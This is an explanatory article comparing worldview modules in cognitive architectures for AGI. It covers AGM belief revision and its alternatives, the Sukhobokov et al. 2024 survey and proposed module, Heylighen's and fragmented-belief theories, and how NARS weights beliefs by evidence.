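# Worldview modules in cognitive architectures for artificial general intelligence

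## Worldviews, beliefs and modules: the ideas needed to compare designs

A worldview module is the part of an artificial mind that forms, keeps and applies a general picture of what exists, how it works, what matters, and where the agent stands in the world. The idea comes from research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or systems with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. In *A Universal Knowledge Model and Cognitive Architecture for Prototyping AGI*, Sukhobokov, Belousov and colleagues (2024) found such a module in ten of the 42 designs they examined, and proposed a new design with a more ambitious worldview module. The ten modules differ considerably in what they store and how they use it, so comparing them requires terms with fixed meanings.

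### Architectures and beliefs

All of these designs are cognitive architectures. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space*, divides any system into an architecture, which is the set of mechanisms that stay fixed over time, and variations, which may change. A cognitive architecture is the architecture of a mind, and the agent's memories are its variations. For example, an architecture might specify that there is a long-term memory, that a retrieval process searches it, and that a planner receives only what retrieval returns. The memory's contents, such as the rules of chess or a recipe for soup, are variations.

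In this division, a worldview is content, which designers load or the agent learns, and which can change. A worldview module is the machinery that stores and processes that content, so two agents with identical modules could hold opposite worldviews.

A belief is a statement that the agent treats as true, or as true to some degree, when it reasons and acts. An agent does not believe the physics in a scanned textbook just because the file is on its disk. Most formal theories represent beliefs as sentences. Sentences miss some aspects of belief, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* they are the best general-purpose representation now available. "Belief" is a more accurate word than "knowledge" because, as Shapiro (1998) noted in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, no such system can guarantee that anything in its store is true.

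### What a worldview is not

The English word "worldview" translates the German *Weltanschauung*, and philosophers have used both loosely. The philosopher Leo Apostel, who was more definite than most, wanted a worldview to contain an explanation of the world, a view of where it is heading, values, a theory of action, a theory of knowledge, and an account of the worldview's own origins. Few AI designs come close to having all six, and a looser definition is enough for comparing them. In this looser sense, a worldview is a connected body of general beliefs about what exists, how it works, what matters and where the agent stands in it. The beliefs are connected in that giving up one makes others harder to keep.

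Three other things are easy to confuse with this, and a delivery robot waiting at a kerb could have all of them. The first is its world model, which predicts that an approaching van will reach the crossing in three seconds. *Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes world models as internal representations for simulating, predicting and planning. The predictions can be excellent even if the robot has no stated beliefs.

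The robot's knowledge base is its store of statements, such as "the depot closes at 18:00". A knowledge base can contain a worldview, but thousands of statements about closing times do not form one.

The robot's values determine how it ranks outcomes. For example, it prefers a late parcel to an injured pedestrian. Another robot could agree with it on every fact about the street and still have the opposite preference. The robot's worldview, if it has one, consists of beliefs such as "people can suffer and parcels cannot" and "I am a machine that people built, and they can switch me off".

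How far to separate values from worldview is partly a design decision. Apostel included values in the worldview. Sukhobokov and colleagues give ethical assessment and goal management their own modules, although their worldview module also holds the main goals of the agent's existence.

### Three tests for a worldview module

A module is a component with its own function, its own data and a defined way for other components to access it. In Sukhobokov and colleagues' proposed design, each module keeps a separate section of a common knowledge base, and other modules request knowledge from it over a shared channel. Not every architecture separates its modules this clearly, and some have no component labelled "beliefs". The labels on a diagram are therefore unreliable, and three tests work better.

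The storage test requires a system to store its beliefs in an identifiable place. An engineer should be able to point to the structure that holds "the Earth is a planet", read it, and change it without rebuilding the rest of the system. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns around whenever its bumper hits something behaves as though it believed walls were solid, but it fails the test because it stores no such belief.

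The stored beliefs must also include general claims, not only facts about the current task. This rules out more systems than one might expect. *Some Epistemological Problems with the Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures* (2015) describes the knowledge in cognitive architectures as usually ad hoc, specific to one domain, or tied to particular tasks. The boundary between general and task-specific claims is not sharp. "Unsupported blocks fall" is a general claim, but a fairly narrow one in a program that only stacks blocks. A reasonable rule of thumb is whether the claim would still be useful if the agent's task changed completely.

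The consultation test requires that other components, such as the planner or the part that learns, actually use the stored beliefs. One can check this by replacing "drivers usually stop at red lights" with its opposite and seeing whether the robot plans a different route. If the plan stays the same whatever the store contains, the planner is not using the beliefs.

An architecture could pass all three tests even if its beliefs are false or it can't handle more than one worldview. It could then make serious errors the first time it reads two sources that disagree.

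### Two pages about the age of the Earth

Suppose an agent reads a geology page that gives the Earth's age as about 4.5 billion years, then a religious page that gives it as about 6,000 years. A good agent answers "about 4.5 billion years" when a user asks how old the Earth is, and "about 6,000 years" when the user asks what the community behind the religious page believes. Each answer is easy to produce separately, but it is difficult to produce both from one body of beliefs.

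The simplest thing the agent could do is copy both pages into its store as beliefs. To see what follows, let P be the statement "the Earth is more than a million years old". The geology page implies P and the religious page implies not-P. Let Q be any other statement whatever, say "the bridge on Mill Lane is closed". In classical logic, three lines lead from the Earth to the bridge:

1. P, and not-P. (The agent has accepted both pages.)
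2. P or Q. (This follows from P, because an "or" statement is true if either half is.)
3. Q. (One half of line 2 must hold, and not-P excludes the other half.)

Nothing in the argument depends on what Q is, so the agent can prove just as easily that the bridge is open. Logicians call this the principle of explosion, and William of Soissons gave a proof of it in the twelfth century. Because every statement follows from the store, the store gives no information to a program that answers questions by checking what follows from it. Real programs search for proofs under time limits, so they would not assert everything at once. The agent would probably behave normally for a while and then give an answer that depended on which proof its search happened to reach first. This behavior may be worse than asserting everything, because it is harder to notice.

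One response is to use a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Shapiro describes SNePS, a reasoning system that does this with a variant of relevance logic. The disagreement about geology then doesn't affect the agent's reasoning about the bridge, but the agent still holds both P and not-P, so it has no settled answer for a user who wants to know how old the Earth is. To settle the disagreement, the agent needs a way to change its beliefs, and Sukhobokov and colleagues accordingly treat the theory of belief revision as the foundation for dealing with worldviews.

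### Belief revision and the success postulate

The standard theory comes from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985 and whose initials give it the name AGM. It represents what an agent believes as a belief set, K, which contains every logical consequence of its own members. No real agent has worked out all the consequences of its beliefs, so this is an idealisation. One way to make sense of it, due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, is to read K as everything the agent is committed to believing. Writing Cn for "all the logical consequences of", the theory has three operations:

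- Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from what remains.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would conflict with it. The usual construction contracts by the opposite of p and then expands: K ∗ p = (K ÷ not-p) + p.

Go back to the agent after it has read the geology page and before it reads the religious one. It believes P. Suppose it also believes that laboratories have measured rocks as billions of years old, and that their dating methods are reliable. If it expands by not-P, it gets the explosion. There is no way back from this within the theory, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there is only one inconsistent belief set, namely the whole language. An agent that contradicts itself about the Earth ends up in exactly the same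 state as one that contradicts itself about a bridge, and no later repair can recover the difference. (The problem is milder for belief bases, which are sets of sentences that leave out mere consequences. There are many different inconsistent bases, so a repair has something to work with.)

Revision avoids the explosion, but the agent must give up more than P. It must also drop the figure of 4.5 billion years, which implies P, and at least one of two other beliefs that together imply P: the measurements and the reliability of the methods. Under the theory, the agent should lose as little as possible and give up the least entrenched beliefs, meaning those with the least value for explanation and inquiry. Laws of nature should generally outlast single facts. By that standard, the agent should perhaps keep its physics and draw the strange conclusion, from one web page, that the laboratories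 misreported their measurements.

Almeida and Casals (2026) observe in *From Doyle to AGM* that AGM offers limited guidance on how to obtain the required ranking of beliefs from users, data or experts. They add that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case, which is a serious obstacle for an agent with a large store of beliefs.

Revision is constrained by six basic postulates, most of which are weak. For example, if the new sentence is consistent, the resulting beliefs should be consistent, and rewording the sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference. The success postulate is much stronger. It requires that p always belongs to K ∗ p, which means the agent ends up believing whatever it hears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most controversial of the six.

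Success is sensible enough where somebody has already checked the input. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, and a new statute does normally override an old one. For an agent that reads unvetted sources it is dangerous, in several ways:

- The agent's view of the Earth's age depends on reading order. After the religious page it believes not-P, and if it goes back to the geology page it believes P again.
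- The damage spreads. An agent that has stopped trusting rock dating to make room for one page will give different answers about fossils and volcanoes.
- Anyone who can put a page in front of the agent can decide what it believes on any subject, as long as no later page reverses it.
- A single self-contradictory sentence is enough to ruin everything, since the agent must accept that as well.

### Revision without automatic acceptance

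The reply in the literature is non-prioritized revision, in which the agent weighs new information against old without favoring it for being new. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, repeat a common criticism of AGM, that rational agents often reject information that contradicts their beliefs, or accept only part of it. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) describes the trade-off as "sacrificing Success for Consistency".

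One version, Makinson's screened revision, protects a set of core beliefs and rejects any input that conflicts with them. Another, credibility-limited revision, revises normally if the input belongs to a set of credible sentences and otherwise leaves the beliefs unchanged. The operator that Garapa and colleagues study adds an intermediate level for sentences that are not credible enough to accept but are credible enough to cast doubt on existing beliefs. The agent drops the beliefs that contradict such a sentence but does not adopt the sentence. If the agent treated the religious page this way, it would have no opinion on whether the Earth is more than a million years old.

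An agent can also accept only part of an input. Aravanis and Koutras (2026), in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*, give the example of a robot that has to put a cup on a table and fill it. With a broken cup, the sensible result is an empty cup on the table. This is a case of belief update, where the world has changed, whereas the two pages about the Earth disagree about a world that has stayed the same. Selective revision applies the same idea to that kind of disagreement. The agent replaces the input with a weaker sentence that it is prepared to accept, then uses that sentence to revise its beliefs.

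The outcome therefore depends on how the agent judges credibility. An agent that trusts geology will keep its belief that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old. If its designers had made the 6,000-year figure a core belief, screened revision would protect that figure just as firmly and reject the geology page.

Even with the right ranking, these operators determine only whether "the Earth is about 6,000 years old" joins the agent's beliefs, which is one of the user's two questions. If the agent rejects the sentence outright, it learns nothing about the community. It needs a different sentence, "this community believes that the Earth is about 6,000 years old", which is consistent with P. Selective revision does not normally supply this sentence, because the weaker sentence should follow from the original there, and a claim about the Earth's age implies nothing about who believes it. The agent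 has to add the attribution earlier, when it turns the page into a sentence.

Attributing every claim to its source doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent would then have beliefs about web pages but none about the Earth. It needs a rule for when to move from believing that "the geology page gives this age" to believing the age itself. If the user then asks how the community explains fossils, one attributed sentence will not be enough, because the agent would have to reason from the community's assumptions without adopting them. This requires contexts, which are sets of assumptions that apply together, so that only what follows from them counts as believed at that moment.

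## The 2024 survey of 42 architectures and the worldview module it proposed

Sukhobokov and colleagues also want an agent to keep rival sets of assumptions separate and switch between them. They reached this view by listing the functions of a human-like mind and looking for each one in existing designs. Their paper combines a survey with a proposal, and the proposal is more useful because readers cannot check much of the survey.

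### Forty-two architectures and 16 functions

The survey draws on two earlier reviews, one of which is Kotseruba and Tsotsos's *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016). These can't have been its only sources for the 42 architectures, since some of the publications it cites for them date from 2022 and 2023. Sukhobokov and colleagues were looking for designs meant for building AGI, and their table pairs architectures with passages about their purpose. Some passages clearly state this aim, such as John Pollock's description of his architecture OSCAR as being for "generally intelligent agents". Other entries are harder to explain, such as an architecture for computational creativity and one for simulating human behavior. None of the 42 is a language-model agent, although such agents already existed when the survey appeared in January 2024.

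The survey then lists 16 functions as necessary for intelligence comparable to a human's. Two control behavior: "consciousness", which here means managing the agent in real time, and a "subconscious" that runs routine operations. Three connect the agent to its surroundings: input through several senses, output in several forms, and control of limbs and manipulators. The other 11 are goal management, emotional management, ethical assessment, monitoring, learning, social interaction, reflection, task setting, problem solving, self-development (including learning how to learn), and the formation and use of a worldview. The list extends an earlier one and is based partly on introspection, for which the authors analyzed their own daily actions and, as they put it, "listened to ourselves sensitively".

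No architecture in the survey had more than 60% of the 16 functions, so the best had at most nine. Readers can't reproduce this figure from the paper, because it shows which architectures have a given function for only four of the 16: consciousness, the subconscious, worldview and reflection. The figure also depends on which functions are on the list. Someone who doubts that AGI needs emotional management, for example, won't consider its absence a flaw. The paper's proposed design has a module for every function on the list, so it necessarily scores 100%.

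### The ten designs with a worldview module

The table below lists the ten designs, the year of the publication the survey cites for each, and which of the other three functions each one has, according to the survey.

| Design | Publication cited | Other functions credited |
|---|---|---|
| NARS | 2013 | none |
| Sigma | 2014 | reflection |
| MBCA | 2020 | consciousness |
| GLAIR | 2010 | subconscious; consciousness in part |
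| H-CogAff | 2005 | reflection |
| EM-ONE | 2005 | reflection |
| CAMAL | 2003 | reflection |
| SMCA | 2008 | reflection |
| Clarion | 2016 | consciousness, subconscious, reflection |
| OSCAR | 2008 | none |

Clarion is the only one of the 42 architectures with all four functions. Besides the ten, Sukhobokov and colleagues list well over a dozen research architectures that cover only some aspects of human activity. The named ones are A-CRIBB, CASPAR, CogAff, CogToM, CoJACK, CRIBB, ICARUS, InnovA, MAMID, SACA, Scruff and SW-CASPAR.

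The survey gives no criterion for when a worldview module is present, but its list of research architectures suggests that it used a loose one. InnovA designs analog circuits. CRIBB models how children reason about intentions and beliefs, and CogToM implements theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. One unnamed entry is a developmental psychology primer on how children and adults reason about belief, not a machine design. The survey most likely counted any design that represents beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. A worldview requires more, since a program can track what a child thinks is in a box without having a general picture of the world.

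If representing beliefs was enough, however, the list should also include CogPrime, a design by Ben Goertzel and colleagues that is among the 42. CogPrime stores statements with degrees of truth and confidence attached, much as NARS does, but the survey lists it as having a subconscious and no worldview. So some of the ten may not belong on the list, and at least CogPrime is probably missing from it.

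The counting is careless elsewhere too. The paper states that "only four" of the 42 have an explicit consciousness component, then lists nine and adds GLAIR. Perhaps the list grew between drafts and nobody updated the number. "Ten of 42" is therefore a poor statistic, though the ten are a reasonable set of designs to examine.

Searching for the word "worldview" would not have produced a better count. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "worldview model" for robots that communicate with people. This model is part of the Sign-Based World Model, a design that is not among the 42. It has an emotional component, a behavioral component for everyday scenarios, and a semantic component for logical inference. Only the semantic component seems meant to hold stated beliefs.

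According to Sukhobokov and colleagues, designers either build worldview elements into these systems at the start or let them form through training. This rules out little, because there are few other ways for a machine to acquire beliefs. They also report that all the elements concern operational aspects of the agent's activity. This second finding is more interesting if it is correct, because the agents would then have beliefs such as "this door opens inwards" but none about where the universe came from.

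According to the survey, none of these designs considers conflicting worldviews, such as scientific, religious and mythological ones. This describes what the designers intended, but the architectures may be capable of more. GLAIR, for example, can keep incompatible sets of assumptions separate, even if no one has used it to represent a religion.

### What the proposed module stores

The worldview module that Sukhobokov and colleagues propose has its own section of the knowledge base, which holds a picture of the agent's world and the agent's place in it, along with the agent's main goals. The scientific picture of the world is the base, and the agent updates it as new scientific knowledge becomes available. The section also holds mythological pictures, several religious ones, and some "alternative scientific" ones, each with an explanation of why it is not correct. The agent needs these to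 understand history, art and social relationships. For example, an agent that knew no Greek myths would understand little of a painting of Icarus.

For the age of the Earth, the section might contain entries like these:

- Scientific picture: the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, as measurements of radioactive decay in rocks show.
- One religious picture: God created the Earth about 6,000 years ago.
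- Explanation attached to the religious picture: the figure comes from adding up generations in a scripture, and many rocks are far older.
- The agent's place: I am a program that people built to answer questions.
- A main goal: help users find out what is true.

The consciousness module consults the worldview as it manages the agent's actions, and the learning module compares new claims with it. As described, the design therefore passes the tests of storage, generality and consultation.

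The explanations are a weak point. One is easy to write for the 6,000-year figure, because geology contradicts it directly. But religions also teach that life has a purpose and that people should forgive each other, and geology contradicts neither. The design treats a religion as a failed scientific theory, which fits only some of what a religion contains. The paper also leaves open whether designers write the explanations or the agent works them out.

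The knowledge base's format suits rival worldviews better than this description of the module suggests. An ordinary graph has two classes of element, vertices and the edges that join them. Sukhobokov and colleagues start from an annotated metagraph, which has five: vertices, edges, attributes, and metavertices and metaedges, which can contain whole pieces of graph. They then add functions and several dozen more types of element for texts, images, neural networks and other forms of knowledge. A structure with more than two classes of element is called an archigraph.

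Metavertices can overlap. One could contain the geologists' picture and another the religious community's, with "the Earth has one moon" in both and a different age for the Earth in each. The authors also plan to include epistemic operators, which express what someone knows or believes. With these, the agent could store "this community believes that the Earth is about 6,000 years old" without storing the age as a fact. The graph also records where each item came from. The authors do not describe using any of this for worldviews, but it would be a natural way to build the worldview module they want.

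### What happens to a new claim

Suppose this agent already has the scientific picture and reads the religious page about the age of the Earth. The claim travels through the design as follows:

1. An input module converts the page into knowledge, for example a piece of graph that gives the Earth's age as 6,000 years.
2. The input module sends this to the consciousness and subconscious modules. It also puts a version without "unnecessary details" on the common knowledge bus, a channel that connects all the modules.
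3. Every module on the bus receives the claim and may save it in its own section, use it or ignore it.
4. The learning module compares the claim with what the agent already has. If there is no contradiction, it links the claim to existing knowledge. If there is one, it can discard the claim, or store it with a mark that indicates the contradiction. Discarding is for claims that strongly contradict the worldview, the agent's ethical assessments or its existing knowledge.

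Many other architectures use a working memory instead of the bus. This is a shared workspace that modules inspect when they need something. Sukhobokov and colleagues object that an item may be gone by the time a module looks for it. The bus delivers everything to every module, which takes more processing and memory but keeps all the modules up to date.

The agent would presumably discard the claim that the Earth is 6,000 years old, because it strongly contradicts the scientific picture. This is better than believing whichever page the agent read last, and it is closest to screened revision, with the worldview as the protected core.

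The same rule would also block scientific discoveries. Around 1900, the physicist Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old carried great authority. An agent with that figure in its scientific picture would have treated the first radioactive dates, which were many times older, as a strong contradiction. Step 4 allows it to discard or mark those dates, but not to give up Kelvin's figure. The survey calls for the scientific picture to change with new knowledge and mentions that the agent may seek clarification of a contradictory claim, but it gives no procedure for deciding when to give up the old belief.

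Another rule makes changes even harder. A module can edit its own section freely, but knowledge that several modules need can go in a common section, where every module with access must approve any change. The age of the Earth might well be stored there, in which case one module could block a correction that all the others accept. Keeping separate copies avoids this problem, but then the copies can disagree.

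It is also unclear whether the input module keeps the source of the claim. An agent that rejects "the Earth is about 6,000 years old" still needs to learn that the community believes it. If the input module removes the community's name as an unnecessary detail, most modules never receive it. Otherwise, the worldview module could file the claim under the right religion even though the learning module has rejected it as a fact. The design permits this because each module processes its input in its own way, but the paper does not require it.

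When an agent stores both a belief and its opposite, marking a claim avoids the principle of explosion only if the agent's reasoning processes skip the marked claim or treat it differently from other claims.

### Switching between rival worldviews

Sukhobokov and colleagues set out in one sentence what an agent needs to use several worldviews together. The worldviews should be independent models, and the agent should switch between them dynamically, depending on the context. A deeper layer, common to all the models, should contain knowledge of how relevant each one is and when it applies.

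Switching to another model requires more than storing it with an explanation of its mistakes. The agent has to draw conclusions from that model's assumptions, at least for a while.

Suppose the deeper layer has two rules. If a user asks about the physical world and names no community, the agent uses the scientific model. If a user asks what a community believes, the agent uses that community's model and attributes the answer. These rules give the right answer to both of the user's questions about the Earth's age. For the follow-up question about fossils, the agent switches to the religious model, finds the belief that a worldwide flood buried many animals at once, and reports that the community explains fossils this way. The agent never uses "The Earth is more than a million years old" and its opposite together, so the contradiction causes no explosion.

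This is a good answer to the problem of the two pages, but it is less convincing for harder questions. A user might ask, "Which came first, the Grand Canyon or the Flood?" In the scientific model there was no worldwide flood, so the question has a false premise. In the religious model the Flood came first and carved the canyon. A helpful reply would give the scientific account and then explain what the community believes, so something has to compare and combine the outputs of both models. The deeper layer is the obvious candidate, but it would then need to do a good deal of reasoning, and in the proposal it has only knowledge about when to use each model.

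The agent also has to keep track of which model each conclusion came from. While using the religious model, it might conclude that a certain fossil is less than 6,000 years old. If it saves this in the common section without a label, it could later treat it as a fact while using the scientific model. So the agent has to keep the models independent when it writes to memory as well as when it answers questions.

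"Context" is a vague word here. If it includes the user's identity, then when a member of the religious community asks how old the Earth is, the agent might switch to the religious model and tell the user what the user already believes. Other users would get a different answer to the same question. The explanations attached to the religious picture suggest that this is not the intended behavior, but a rule to "switch by context", with no further detail, would allow it.

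The hardest part of the requirement is making the deeper layer common to all the models. Some of its contents could be neutral, such as arithmetic or records of who believes what. But a rule like "Use the scientific model for questions about the physical world" is not neutral, because a committed member of the religious community would reject it. The agent needs some such rule, or it could never give a plain answer about the Earth. In practice, then, the deeper layer has its own worldview, which is the one the agent really believes. This is no reason to abandon the design, but the designers still have to choose a worldview, and they do so in the layer that decides which model to use.

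### Heylighen's reconciliation of science and stories

Sukhobokov and colleagues cite one earlier method for using contradictory worldviews together, which they attribute to Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and dismiss as "quite primitive and not suitable for AGI". In their description, the agent acts as a character in a game journey full of the challenges and mysteries that underlie myths. The description is unfair, because Heylighen was trying to do something else.

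Heylighen (2009), in *Life is an Adventure!*, asked why mythical and religious worldviews remain popular despite the strong evidence for science. He hypothesized that the form of science explains this more than its content does. Scientific knowledge is expressed as laws that are meant to hold for everyone at all times, with as little uncertainty as possible. Myths are stories, which unfold in time, happen to someone in particular and have uncertain outcomes, and people absorb and remember stories more easily than laws.

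Heylighen then argued that life is more like a story than a law. An agent, in his sense, is anything that pursues goals with limited knowledge, such as a cell, a firm or a person. Along the way it meets dangers, opportunities and surprises. It corrects its course after the dangers, exploits the opportunities it knows about, and explores in the hope of finding better ones. The result is an adventure with much the same shape as the hero's journey that the scholar Joseph Campbell found in myths around the world.

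To connect this with physics, Heylighen used a quantity he called prospect, which is how far ahead an agent can foresee. A cannonball has no prospect, while the ideal observer in Newtonian physics, who can calculate the whole future, has infinite prospect. Living agents are somewhere between the two, so Newton's picture becomes the limiting case of a more general theory.

The theory merges two worldviews into one, which Heylighen presents as an extension of the scientific worldview. His agents do not store two contradictory pictures or switch between them. He discusses software, including a simulation in which virtual agents search for food and water while avoiding predators, but he does not propose an architecture for AGI. A later version, Heylighen (2010), has almost the same abstract, and its archive lists it under psychology, biology, complexity theory and philosophy.

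Heylighen's theory reconciles the form of a law with the form of a story, but the two pages about the Earth give different ages, 4.5 billion years and 6,000, and the theory doesn't settle which is right. Heylighen would side with the geologists, since he counts creationism among "irrational belief systems".

His view of myths and fairy tales would, however, improve the proposed module. He thinks they typically teach rules of behavior, such as "help the weak" or "get informed well before undertaking a major enterprise". A story can teach such a rule well even if none of its events happened. If the module stored a myth only with an explanation of why it is not correct, the agent would know that Icarus never flew but might miss the warning about overconfidence.

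### Fragmented belief

Sukhobokov and colleagues also cite two chapters from the philosophical collection *The Fragmented Mind* (2021), one by Andy Egan and the other by Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum. They accurately say that the chapters consider a fragmented worldview, but say nothing more about them. The theory deserves more attention because it comes closer to their requirement than Heylighen's paper does.

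According to the fragmented theory, a person has several separate bodies of belief, and different ones guide the person in different situations. Each may be internally consistent even if they contradict one another. The usual picture is that a person's beliefs form a single connected web, in which a change in one place can affect any other. Bendaña and Mandelbaum use evidence from cognitive science to defend the fragmented theory as an account of how human memory stores beliefs.

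The philosopher David Lewis had earlier given an example from his own life. He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. But Lewis did not believe everything, as the principle of explosion would require of a perfect reasoner. He used different beliefs on different occasions, and corrected the conflict when he noticed it.

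Fragmentation therefore provides independent models and a form of switching by context. It does not need a deeper layer that knows when each model applies, because the situation can bring a fragment to mind without any judgment about whether it is the right one. A geologist who grew up in the religious community might give one age for the Earth at work and another at a family dinner, sincerely believing each at the time and never noticing the conflict. The agent that Sukhobokov and colleagues want should believe only the scientific figure and know that it is reasoning from someone else's assumptions when it uses the other. That would require the deeper layer, which neither Heylighen's theory nor the fragmented picture explains how to build.

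### How much of the design exists

Sukhobokov and colleagues say they describe only five of their architecture's 17 components in detail, including the knowledge base and the worldview module. Even so, the worldview module gets just one paragraph in the overview and two under its own heading, mostly about other people's work. They give no algorithm for switching and report no experiment. The knowledge base would need a new kind of database, which they say still has to be developed. They mention prototypes in progress and warn that the first ones may lack some of the modules. The bibliography dblp lists a 2022 paper by members of the group on implementing "minimal consciousness" in a cyber-physical system, so they had some experience of building a much smaller part of such an agent.

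The third version of the paper appeared on 27 January 2024, 16 days after the first, and still has the mistaken count of architectures with consciousness. The authors planned a continuation that would describe the remaining modules. As of June 2024, dblp listed the survey only as a preprint.

The open web has almost no role in the design. Sukhobokov and colleagues mention knowledge graphs that draw on social networks, and search-engine indexes as one kind of partially formalized knowledge, meaning data that has structure but lacks the connections needed to interpret it. They do not discuss unreliable websites or people who publish false claims on purpose. This omission matters because the learning module tests a new claim mainly by comparing it with what the agent already knows. The claim that the Earth is 6,000 years old would contradict much of that knowledge, but a false claim that the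 bridge on Mill Lane is closed would probably contradict none of it, so the agent would accept it.

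## NARS: beliefs weighted by evidence

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) would also accept a false claim that the bridge on Mill Lane is closed. But it would attach two numbers to the claim to record how much evidence the agent has and how much of it is favorable, and later evidence could change both. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has worked on NARS since the early 1990s as a design for a general-purpose thinking machine.

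In *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, Wang (2010) defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Knowledge is insufficient because questions go beyond what the agent knows, and new information may contradict what it has already learned. Resources are insufficient because the agent never has enough time or memory to consider everything relevant. Wang treats both as permanent conditions. Such an agent can't work out all the consequences of its beliefs, as an ideal AGM agent does, or search a large store of beliefs for every contradiction. It also can't treat any belief about the world as an axiom, which is why the system is called non-axiomatic.

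### Where NARS keeps its beliefs

*The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) describes an open-source version of NARS with an inference engine, a main memory, and channels and buffers for input and output. None of these parts is dedicated to forming a worldview. The memory is a network of concepts, including one for "bird" and one for the statement "birds fly". The concept for a statement contains a table of beliefs about it, so "the Earth is a planet" and "the depot closes at 18:00" would each have the same kind of table.

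A NARS agent gets its beliefs from input or inference. If it learns that swans are birds and that birds fly, it can conclude that swans fly. If it learns that swans are birds and that swans swim, it can conclude, much more tentatively, that birds swim. Its picture of the universe would consist of the general statements it had collected in these ways, stored in the same memory as everyday details such as its delivery schedule.

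NARS meets the tests of storage, generality and consultation. An engineer can find a belief in its table, the formal language allows statements on any subject, and the inference engine works on each task by combining it with an item from the store. But the whole memory meets these tests, rather than a distinct part of it, so Sukhobokov and colleagues were generous to credit NARS with a worldview component. They did not credit it with reflection, though they had better grounds for doing so. *DriftScript*, a 2026 paper that introduces a language for programming NARS agents, lists self-monitoring and introspection as the ninth level of Wang's logic. The 2020 design also lets the agent sense how satisfied, alert and busy it is, and how well its "body" is working. These readings are the closest NARS comes to a built-in view of the agent's own place in the world.

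### Frequency and confidence

The truth value of a statement in NARS is a pair of numbers. Let w+ be the amount of positive evidence the agent has for the statement, and w the total amount of evidence, positive and negative. Then:

- Frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive: f = w+/w.
- Confidence compares the evidence the agent has now with what it will have in the near future: c = w/(w + k).

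The constant k sets how much new evidence counts as "the near future". It is usually 1, according to Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*.

In *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Wang (2001) shows why a belief needs two numbers by comparing an agent that has seen one crow, which was black, with an agent that has seen 10,000 crows, all black. Both have f = 1 for "crows are black", but the first has c = 0.5 and the second has c = 0.9999. A single probability of 0.5 would be similarly ambiguous. It might mean that the agent knows nothing, or that it has a thousand items of evidence split evenly, and the next item should matter far more in the first case. In *Formalization of Evidence*, Wang (2011) therefore argues that any system open to new evidence needs at least two numbers per belief.

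"Confidence" is a slightly misleading name. It measures how stable the frequency, f, is, and an agent can be highly confident that the evidence on some question is evenly split. After k more units of evidence, f must lie between w+/(w + k) and (w+ + k)/(w + k), an interval of width 1 − c. Further evidence could move f outside this interval. Wang says explicitly that higher confidence does not make a judgment truer.

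Each input comes with a truth value, and the inference rules calculate the truth values of conclusions, so the agent does not usually find w by counting evidence. With k = 1, a confidence of 0.9 means that the agent treats the statement as though it had nine ideal observations. Whoever converts a web page into input therefore decides how much evidence the page contains when they set the confidence.

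### Pooling the two pages

When two beliefs about the same statement come from distinct evidence, NARS combines them by adding up the evidence. Wang calls this operation revision, although it works very differently from revision in AGM. Take the statement "the Earth is billions of years old", and suppose the geology page supplies ten items of evidence, nine of them positive, while the religious page supplies five, only one of them positive:

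| Source | w+ | w | f | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geology page | 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Religious page | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Both pages, pooled | 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The agent stores only f and c, but it can calculate the amount of evidence as w = kc/(1 − c). The new frequency is an average of the old ones, weighted by evidence, and the new confidence is higher than either of the old ones. The order in which the agent reads the pages makes no difference, so the religious page gets no extra weight for being the latest, as it would under AGM's success postulate.

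General beliefs can grow in the same way. Wang (2013), in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, a reissue of a 1993 conference paper, describes an agent that learns that doves are birds and that about 90% of them fly. It infers that birds fly, with f = 0.9 but c of only 0.29, because it has evidence from just one kind of bird. Swans provide the same evidence again and raise c to 0.45. Then the agent learns that penguins are birds and don't fly. The frequency drops to 0.6, but confidence rises again, to 0.55. (Wang set k to 2 at the time.)

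Averaging works better for claims about whether birds fly than for claims about the Earth's age. Some birds fly and others don't, so an intermediate frequency describes birds well. The Earth has only one age, so if two sources disagree about it, at least one is wrong, and the average keeps part of the error. The agent still favors the correct answer here, but only because the geology page contained more evidence.

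NARS uses a choice rule to pick among several answers. Between two versions of the same statement, it picks the one with higher confidence, so a question about the Earth would get the pooled answer. Between different statements, such as two candidates for the best route, it picks the one with the higher expectation, e = c(f − 1/2) + 1/2, which pulls f towards one half when there is little evidence. *Inference Rules*, a set of Wang's course notes, compares a perfect record of n successes in n trials with a record of 19 in 20. Which one wins depends on n and k. With k = 1 the two tie at n = 6, so seven straight successes are enough to win. With k = 10 it takes 16. Wang calls k a "personality parameter", since a larger value makes the agent more cautious.

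### Contradictions and forgetting

The agent keeps the two original beliefs after pooling them. The table for "the Earth is billions of years old" then holds three versions of the statement, each with a different truth value, which is inconsistent by Wang's definition. *The self-organization of beliefs*, from his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, presents this as a normal result of limited resources. The agent draws different conclusions from different fragments of its experience, and it can't base every conclusion on all of that experience. Sometimes it shouldn't try, for example when it reasons by analogy from one special case.

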